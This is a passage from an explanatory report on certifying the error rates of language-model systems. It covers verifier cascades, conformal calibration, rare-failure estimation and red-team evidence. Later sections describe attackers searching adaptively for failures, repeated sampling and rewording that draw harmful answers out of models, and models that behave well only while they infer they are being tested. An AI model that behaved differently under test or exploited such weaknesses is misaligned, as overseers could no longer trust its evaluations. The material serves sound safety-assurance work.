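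If the company wants to limit errors in released outputs, it can run each calibration task through the whole loop and label only the outputs that are released. Because each run already includes any retries, the usual 299 error-free cases are enough to certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

Adding more checks to each output helps less when the checks share errors, as described earlier. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes a system that releases an answer only if several checks all accept it. An error that gets past the first check is likely to be a kind that such checks miss, so the errors left for the second check are harder to catch. In the paper's main example, half the answers are wrong before checking, each check catches 70% of errors on average and never rejects a right answer, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a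 correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, five of them would leave 0.24% of released answers wrong. With the correlation, the share is 4.7%, about 20 times as high.

If the checker always misses the same tenth of the errors, at least 9.1% of the released answers will be wrong, however many times the company repeats the check. This figure is calculated from a model, not measured, but it supports Han's advice to use a check that relies on different evidence instead of repeating the same one.

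### Adding up errors in a cascade

In a cascade of models, the accepted errors per query at each stage add up exactly to the cascade's total. Sun and colleagues use this to give each stage its own share of an overall error budget. Their method, CompCRC, constructs several candidate sets of budgets and thresholds, picks one on separate data based on cost and accuracy, and then certifies each stage on labeled queries not used in either step. Each stage must meet the condition from conformal risk control with its own budget as the target, and the cascade goes into use only if every stage passes. Earlier gates don't invalidate this certification because the labeled queries include those that never reach the stage.

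The guarantee is an average that counts a cascade that fails certification as making no errors, so it is weak evidence about a cascade that has passed. With a 1% budget and a single stage, 99 queries without an accepted error are enough to pass, and a cascade with a true error rate of 2% would pass 13.5% of the time. Splitting the 1% budget equally among three stages raises the minimum to 299 queries per stage, though the proof would allow all three stages to use the same queries.

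Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three open models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters. They used 318, 318 and 384 queries to certify the stages and 300 to test the result. Their main comparison uses a budget of 45%, and their cascades passed at budgets as low as 30% to 40%, depending on the benchmark. The table compares the certified cascade with using the 9-billion-parameter model for every query, with costs relative to those of a simple routing rule. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text.

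| Benchmark | Cascade: accepted errors per query | Cascade: cost | Middle model alone: errors per query | Middle model alone: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 1.29 | 15.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 1.11 | 13.3% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 1.11 | 30.7% | 1.07 |

The middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate on all three. CompCRC accepted only four to six fewer errors out of 300 queries than a cascade certified as a whole at the same budget.

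At this budget the cascade hardly works as a gate, because its stages together accepted every query on MMLU and HellaSwag and all but three on GSM8K. When no stage accepts a query, the system returns the most confident answer it has generated, and the guarantee does not count that answer as an error even if it is wrong. A company that wants to control what customers receive would have to send those queries to staff.

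The MMLU certification and test queries also probably differed in difficulty, which would violate the exchangeability that the guarantee requires. The stages' accepted errors per query add up to about 40% on the certification data but 16.7% on the test data. With several hundred queries in each set, chance can't explain that gap.

### Calibrating on the worst stage

When every stage has to succeed, a company can calibrate the stages together. Kotte (2026) notes in *PASC* that if three stages each succeed 90% of the time independently, all three succeed only 72.9% of the time. PASC gives each stage a score that is higher when its output looks less reliable, and keeps only the highest score from each run. All the scores are below a threshold exactly when the highest one is, so the method needs only one threshold. PASC sets it so that a new run's highest score falls below it with probability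 at least 1 − α, on average over calibration sets. The method doesn't need a union bound because the highest score already accounts for the joint behavior of the stages.

Kotte tested PASC on a three-stage system that finds names in news text, links them to a database and assigns each a type. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, PASC kept all stages below their thresholds in 96.4% of test cases. Splitting the allowance equally among the stages, as the union bound suggests, gave 93.4%. Calibrating each stage separately at 90% gave 86.5%, which fell to 53% in a synthetic version with six stages. At an 80% target, PASC reached only 76.6%, while the equal split reached 88.7%.

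These percentages count a case as "covered" when all three stages are confident, whether or not they are right. The scores use the labels that the models *predicted*, for instance one minus the probability of the predicted tag, so a confidently wrong model gets a good score. PASC also accepts a run when all three stages are confident, so its 90% guarantee is in effect a guarantee about the acceptance rate. The experiment doesn't measure the error rate among accepted runs.

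The worst stage is still useful for building a score. The billing company could score a whole run by the lowest success score among its 20 steps, so that the gate accepts a run only if every step clears the threshold. Opoku and Banahene instead use a formula in which several moderate step risks add up to a large one. With either score, the company still has to label complete runs as right or wrong to certify the gate.

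### Auditing steps that are already in place

Sometimes a company can't calibrate the steps together, perhaps because they come from different vendors who each supply only a guarantee for their own part. Li asks how much an audit of complete runs can add to those guarantees. For two steps,

share of runs with an error = error rate of step 1 + error rate of step 2 − share of runs where both fail.

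The union bound leaves out the last term. If the company can prove that the steps often fail on the same runs, it can subtract that overlap.

Li tested a two-step security system that sorts network traffic into categories and then identifies the variant of an attack. The tests ran six language models on each of two datasets. Each step returned a set of possible labels, and an error meant that the set left out the true one. With a 5% error rate allowed at each step, the union bound on the share of runs with an error is 10%. The observed share averaged 7.3%.

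An audit can bound that share directly by counting runs with any error and applying the exact binomial bound. With 397 audited runs on one dataset and 109 on the other, the bound averaged 12.4%, which is worse than the 10% the company had without an audit. With 3,500 and 1,376 runs, it averaged 8.6%. Bounding each step separately and subtracting a lower bound on the overlap gave a higher bound of 9.9% on the larger audit, because it adds the margins of three estimates.

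The 10% is also only an average guarantee, while the audit gives a high-probability bound for the particular systems that Li built.

The overlap between the steps' failures is easy to misjudge. In an earlier version of Li's experiment, the second step's label was just the first step's label renamed, so the two steps failed together almost by definition, with an average correlation of 0.78. When Li gave the second step a real task, the average correlation fell to 0.30, and it was close to zero on one of the datasets. Using different models for the two steps left the correlation about the same, which suggests that the steps failed together because some inputs were hard, not because the steps shared a model.

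With three or more steps, knowing how often each step fails and how often each pair fails together no longer determines how often a run contains an error. Li constructs two three-step systems in which every step fails half the time and every pair fails together 27% of the time. In one, 73% of runs contain an error, and in the other, 96% do. Adding the steps' failure rates and subtracting the rate at which each pair fails together does not give a valid upper bound. Suppose 20 steps each fail on 1% of runs and every pair fails together on 0.5%. There are 190 pairs, so the result would be 20% − 95% = −75%.

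A valid bound, from a 1976 paper by David Hunter, subtracts only enough overlaps to link all the steps without forming a loop. For 20 steps that is 19 overlaps, so the bound is 20% − 9.5% = 10.5%. Li tested only two-step systems, so there is no evidence yet of how well the bound works on longer ones.

At the billing company's target, it isn't worth measuring how often steps fail together. If each step has an error rate of 0.05%, two steps can fail together on at most 0.05% of runs. Even at that rate, the company would need to audit about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure. It could certify the whole system at 1% with 299 audited runs, if all of them were clean.

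## Failures that are too rare to test for or deliberately caused

A company can certify a 1% error rate with 299 clean cases, but some failures have to be far rarer. Suppose the billing assistant could occasionally send one customer's bank details to another. The company might tolerate this once in a million answers, if at all, and some people might try to cause it deliberately. Labeling more cases could in principle certify a rate that low, but the certificate would not cover attacks, because it applies to random queries and attackers choose theirs.

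### One failure in a million

The number of accepted answers that must be checked without finding a failure grows as 1/α, where α is the failure rate to be certified. Certifying a rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 3 million such answers. At five minutes per answer, checking them would take one person about 125 years of full-time work.

Even that certificate may be too weak for a large service. If one answer in a million is a failure, a billion answers contain about 1,000 failures. To show that a billion answers will contain at most one failure on average, the company needs about 3 billion test cases without a failure, three times as many as the answers it plans to release.

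Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a control system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. This requires a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it fails would take 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies in parallel until one fails would take 114 years.

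Another method, which requires less testing, is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend such strict targets because, even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of a failure in 30 years. But they conclude that testing can't show that a system meets these targets. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing.

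The same reasoning applies to a gate. With the uniform prior described earlier, if the first n accepted answers are all clean, the chance that the next m are all clean too is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3 million clean answers, there is an even chance that the next 3 million are all clean and a 0.3% chance that the next billion are.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets the one-in-a-billion target. Language models partly fit this description, because computers can generate millions of answers quickly, but judging those answers is difficult. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found that cheaper computing had made much longer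 tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that decides whether each result is correct, therefore mattered more. If an automatic checker cannot detect one kind of leak, and that kind occurs once in 100,000 answers, 3 million answers can pass the check even though the true rate is ten times a target of one in a million.

### Why independent backups don't rescue the calculation

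A second check seems to offer a way around these numbers. If the gate lets through a leak once in 1,000 answers, and the second check misses one in 1,000 of those leaks, only one answer in a million is a leak that gets past both.

The company still has to show that the second check misses no more than 0.1% of the leaks that got past the gate. The zero-failure test for this takes 2,995 such leaks, and the check must catch all of them. At one leak per 1,000 answers, the company would have to go through about 3 million answers to collect them. It can avoid this only by assuming that the second check works as well on these leaks as on others that are easier to obtain.

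Butler and Finelli considered three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on every decision. Each program is wrong once in a million decisions, and the system makes one decision a second. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Experiments can't settle which figure is right. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failures were a thousand times higher, one in 10 million hours, engineers who ran the system for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing none.

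The assumption that failures are independent has held up poorly where joint failures are common enough to observe. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by the next more likely, even if separate teams wrote them. Backups did make systems more reliable in such experiments, but by much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. The judges and language models described earlier also share errors, so there is no reason to expect a second model to fail independently of the first.

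One practical response is to require less of the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, designers could never claim a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. If they needed a lower risk, they had to add separate safety mechanisms. For the billing company, that could mean giving the assistant no access to other customers' bank details.

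### What a clean test is worth

Tests for harmful behavior usually involve only hundreds of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) used the *likelihood ratio* to calculate how much a clean result from such a test should change someone's mind. This ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

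Suppose an unsafe system fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. On 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, the unsafe system has a 59% chance of no failures (0.999^520) and the acceptable one has a 77% chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should still give the unsafe system a 44% chance after seeing no failures.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates. In each row, the acceptable system fails half as often as the unsafe one, and before the test, the system being tested is equally likely to be either.

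| Failure rate if unsafe | Clean result if unsafe | Clean result if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Chance of unsafe after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

Kaur argues against dismissing safety benchmarks, because if an unsafe system would fail 1% of the time, a clean result on the 520 prompts is strong evidence that the system is acceptable. A single failure would also suggest that the system is acceptable, though less strongly, because the unsafe system would fail about five times on average. If the unsafe rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure is instead evidence that the system is unsafe, and it is more informative than a clean result.

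The evidence in the second row is weak partly because the two rates being compared are close together. But even if the alternative were a system that never fails, the ratio would be 0.59, and the probability that the system is unsafe would fall only to 37%. The 520 clean prompts also support an exact upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, which is useful but provides almost no evidence about whether the rate is as low as one in a million.

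The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. The regulator needs 915 prompts with no unsafe output if the unsafe rate is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%. By the same formula, a rate of one in a million requires about 9.2 million.

### Better tests and prior evidence

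A test can provide more evidence per case if it separates safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of experts runs a complete campaign to make the system fail. The campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If one campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. In the second row of the table, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts.

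These percentages are illustrative, and the result depends on both. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, one failed campaign would cut the odds by only a third. To estimate the first percentage, the team has to try its methods on a system known to be unsafe. Kaur expects the second to be harder to estimate, because it requires systems known to be acceptable. Even a campaign of 100 prompts counts as one trial, because the experts choose each prompt based on the previous replies. A failed campaign is evidence about whether the system has a weakness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary customers would trigger one.

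Another way to estimate the rate of rare failures is to make the model fail more often and reweight the failures, which statisticians call *importance sampling*. A failure that is 10,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

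Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower probabilities, down to one in a billion, by adjusting the model's weights to make a chosen event more likely. In the setting where they could best check the answers, this was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The estimates for GPT-2 were within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. That is impressive at one in a billion, but too imprecise to show that a rate is below a limit when the two are close.

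Yang and colleagues used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Both methods estimate the chance of failure for a single prompt, and that chance can depend heavily on wording. When Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

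Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate failure rates over many prompts without access to a model's weights. They start with random prompts, keep those that come closest to failure, generate variations and repeat. The probability of failure is the product of the probabilities of the steps. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. But they built their prompts from randomly chosen tokens, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a similar idea within a single response, taking more samples from partial outputs that seem to be heading for a failure.

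None of these estimates is an upper bound with a known confidence level. Like the reweighted estimates described earlier, they will be too low if the altered model or the search misses some kinds of failure.

The company could also use evidence from outside the test by combining a modest test with a strong Bayesian prior, but for rare failures the prior has to supply nearly all the evidence. To reach a bound of one in a million after 10,000 clean answers, the company would need earlier experience equivalent to about 2.99 million more clean answers, or 99.7% of the total evidence.

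A good record with similar systems rarely justifies that much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose last n products all met their targets. If the developer started with no opinion about its methods, the chance that the next product also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, even assuming that the new product resembles the old ones.

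### Forecasting from near misses

A model that never failed in a test may still have come close, and a count of zero failures doesn't show how close. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response to that query shows the unwanted behavior. It then extrapolates from the highest probabilities in a test to the highest in a much larger deployment.

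The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, s = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(share of queries with a score above s) ≈ a × s + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have at least a 1-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1-in-1,000 (10^−3) chance. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent by 3/4. The riskiest query in 10,000 should therefore have about a 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 2% chance.

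They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute, although a smaller test that sampled whole responses also went well.

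The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model's replies. The largest deployments in the study were only 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They note that this can happen if the highest scores don't follow a straight line as far as the deployment reaches, or if the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous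 kind, a test with a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 10 billion contains about 100. A forecast based on the other prompts can't account for these unless the model happens to behave similarly on common and rare inputs.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead. They trained models so that the forecast would be accurate, which cut its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement for one small model was a factor of about 3. This training still needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kinds, which is hard to collect for failures nobody has thought of.

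A forecast like this is most useful as a warning. If the line predicts serious failures within a month of release, the company has a good reason to wait. A forecast of no serious failures in that period is some evidence that none will occur, but it provides no guarantee at any stated confidence level.

### When someone chooses the inputs

Suppose now that a person wants the assistant to approve a refund they aren't owed, and can try as often as they like. If each accepted answer has an independent chance α of being a failure, the chance of at least one failure in N accepted answers is

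1 − (1 − α)^N.

| Failure rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure reaches 95% after 299 attempts. The zero-failure test uses the same number because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If a gate's true failure rate is right at its certified limit of 1%, someone who makes as many attempts as the company made in its test has about a 95% chance of getting at least one failure.

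Sometimes a person can get a harmful answer just by repeating the same request. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely response, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each.

These calculations treat each try as an independent random draw, so they underestimate the risk from someone who learns from earlier tries. Suppose customers' questions come in 100 equally common kinds, and the assistant always fails on one kind and never on the others. Its error rate is 1%, so a 1% certificate is correct. With 100 random tries, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Someone who tries each kind once is certain to find the failure within 100 tries, and can then cause it every time.

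The search for a failure is even faster if replies show how close each attempt came. If there were a million kinds of question and each reply revealed which half of the remaining kinds contained the failure, 20 tries would be enough to find it. Real replies reveal much less, but a failure rate of one in a million still doesn't guarantee that finding a failure will take a million tries.

A lower certified rate makes such failures harder to find by chance, but it can't limit how often they occur once somebody has found one. As shown earlier for groups, a kind of question that makes up a share g of the population can have an error rate of up to α/g. An attacker may ask only the worst kind of question, which ordinary customers rarely ask. Kaur makes the general point that without an assumption linking the test inputs to the inputs in use, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure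 rate in use. The success score doesn't add separate protection, because the company tested it on the same ordinary queries.

A system can also behave differently after testing ends. A system that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards is just as likely to produce a clean test as one that always behaves well, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, however many cases the test contains. Kaur adds that if a model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested, a campaign that finds no failures is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

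The random audits of released answers described earlier avoid part of this problem, because they measure the error rate in real use, regardless of who wrote the questions or how the system behaved in tests. But an audit happens too late to prevent the failures it finds, and it can easily miss deliberate failures if there are only a few. If 10 of 100,000 logged answers are deliberate failures, a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including any of them.

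### Guarantees under bounded changes

Some methods cover every change an attacker could make to an input within a stated limit. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that ordinary conformal guarantees don't, because an altered input is no longer exchangeable with the unaltered calibration cases. The usual remedy is to replace each case's score with the worst score that any allowed change could produce. Conformal risk control requires the worst possible loss for every calibration case.

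The same idea works with the zero-failure test. Suppose an attacker can replace any one word of a 20-word question with one of 10 alternatives for that word, and the assistant always gives the same answer to the same words. Each question then has 200 altered versions. The company draws 299 questions at random, runs all the versions and counts a question as a failure if the gate accepts a wrong answer to any of them. If none fails, the company can certify at 95% confidence that at most 1% of questions have a version for which the gate accepts a wrong answer.

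This takes about 60,000 answers instead of 299, and a good gate may well fail. If each version had an independent 0.05% chance of getting a wrong answer through, about 10% of questions would have at least one bad version. The number of versions also grows quickly as the attacker can replace more words. With up to five replaced words, each question has about 1.6 billion versions, so the company would need a mathematical bound on the worst case instead of checking every version. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes that finding the worst-case loss is itself a certification problem.

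One such bound limits how far the score can move. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which deals with controllers for physical systems, adds the largest possible change in the score to the conformal threshold. It gives both average and high-probability versions of the guarantee. If no allowed change to a question can move its success score by more than 0.04, the company could raise its gate's threshold from 0.90 to 0.94. Any altered question that passes would then have passed the old threshold before it was altered. But the change might also turn a right answer into a wrong one, which a limit on the score does not prevent.

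Randomized smoothing adds random noise to every input to bound how much an alteration can change the average result. If the noise is large compared with the allowed alteration, the noisy versions of the original and altered inputs look much alike, so their average results can't differ by much. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) extends this to conformal risk control. Exchangeability still holds because the calibration cases and the new case both receive noise. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the guarantee holds on average and needs a loss that moves in one direction as the setting changes.

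Small changes are easy to define for images, where each pixel is a number, but harder to define for customers' questions. Replacing "before" with "after", for example, barely changes the text but greatly changes its meaning. An attacker can also exceed the limit on the size of a change.

These guarantees assume that the original question is drawn at random. They cover an attacker who alters an ordinary customer's question, but not one who also chooses the question, because that attacker can search for the 1% of questions that have a version that causes a failure.

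### What formal proof must assume

A formal proof can cover every input, including those an attacker chooses, because it doesn't rely on sampling. But it's hard to state what to prove, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a correct answer to every question about a bill. The company could instead prove that its refund software never gives a customer more than they have paid, whatever instructions the assistant sends. An attacker could still get a refund they weren't owed, but only up to that amount.

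Littlewood and Strigini name two problems with relying on a proof. The proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to reduce this risk greatly. More fundamentally, a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. If the payment record can list payments under the wrong customer's name, the program can satisfy the proved rule and still pay the wrong person.

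To allow for this, they suggest estimating the probability that the proof's assumptions hold, and assuming the system fails if they don't. If the company is 99% sure of the assumptions, it can be 99% sure that the failure ruled out by the proof will never happen. This is a different kind of claim from a low failure rate, and it can be much stronger over a long period. Starting from a uniform prior, the company would need about 99 billion clean test cases to be 99% sure from testing alone that a billion future answers will be clean.

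But the 99% itself needs evidence. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that although the tools for formal proof had improved, nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.
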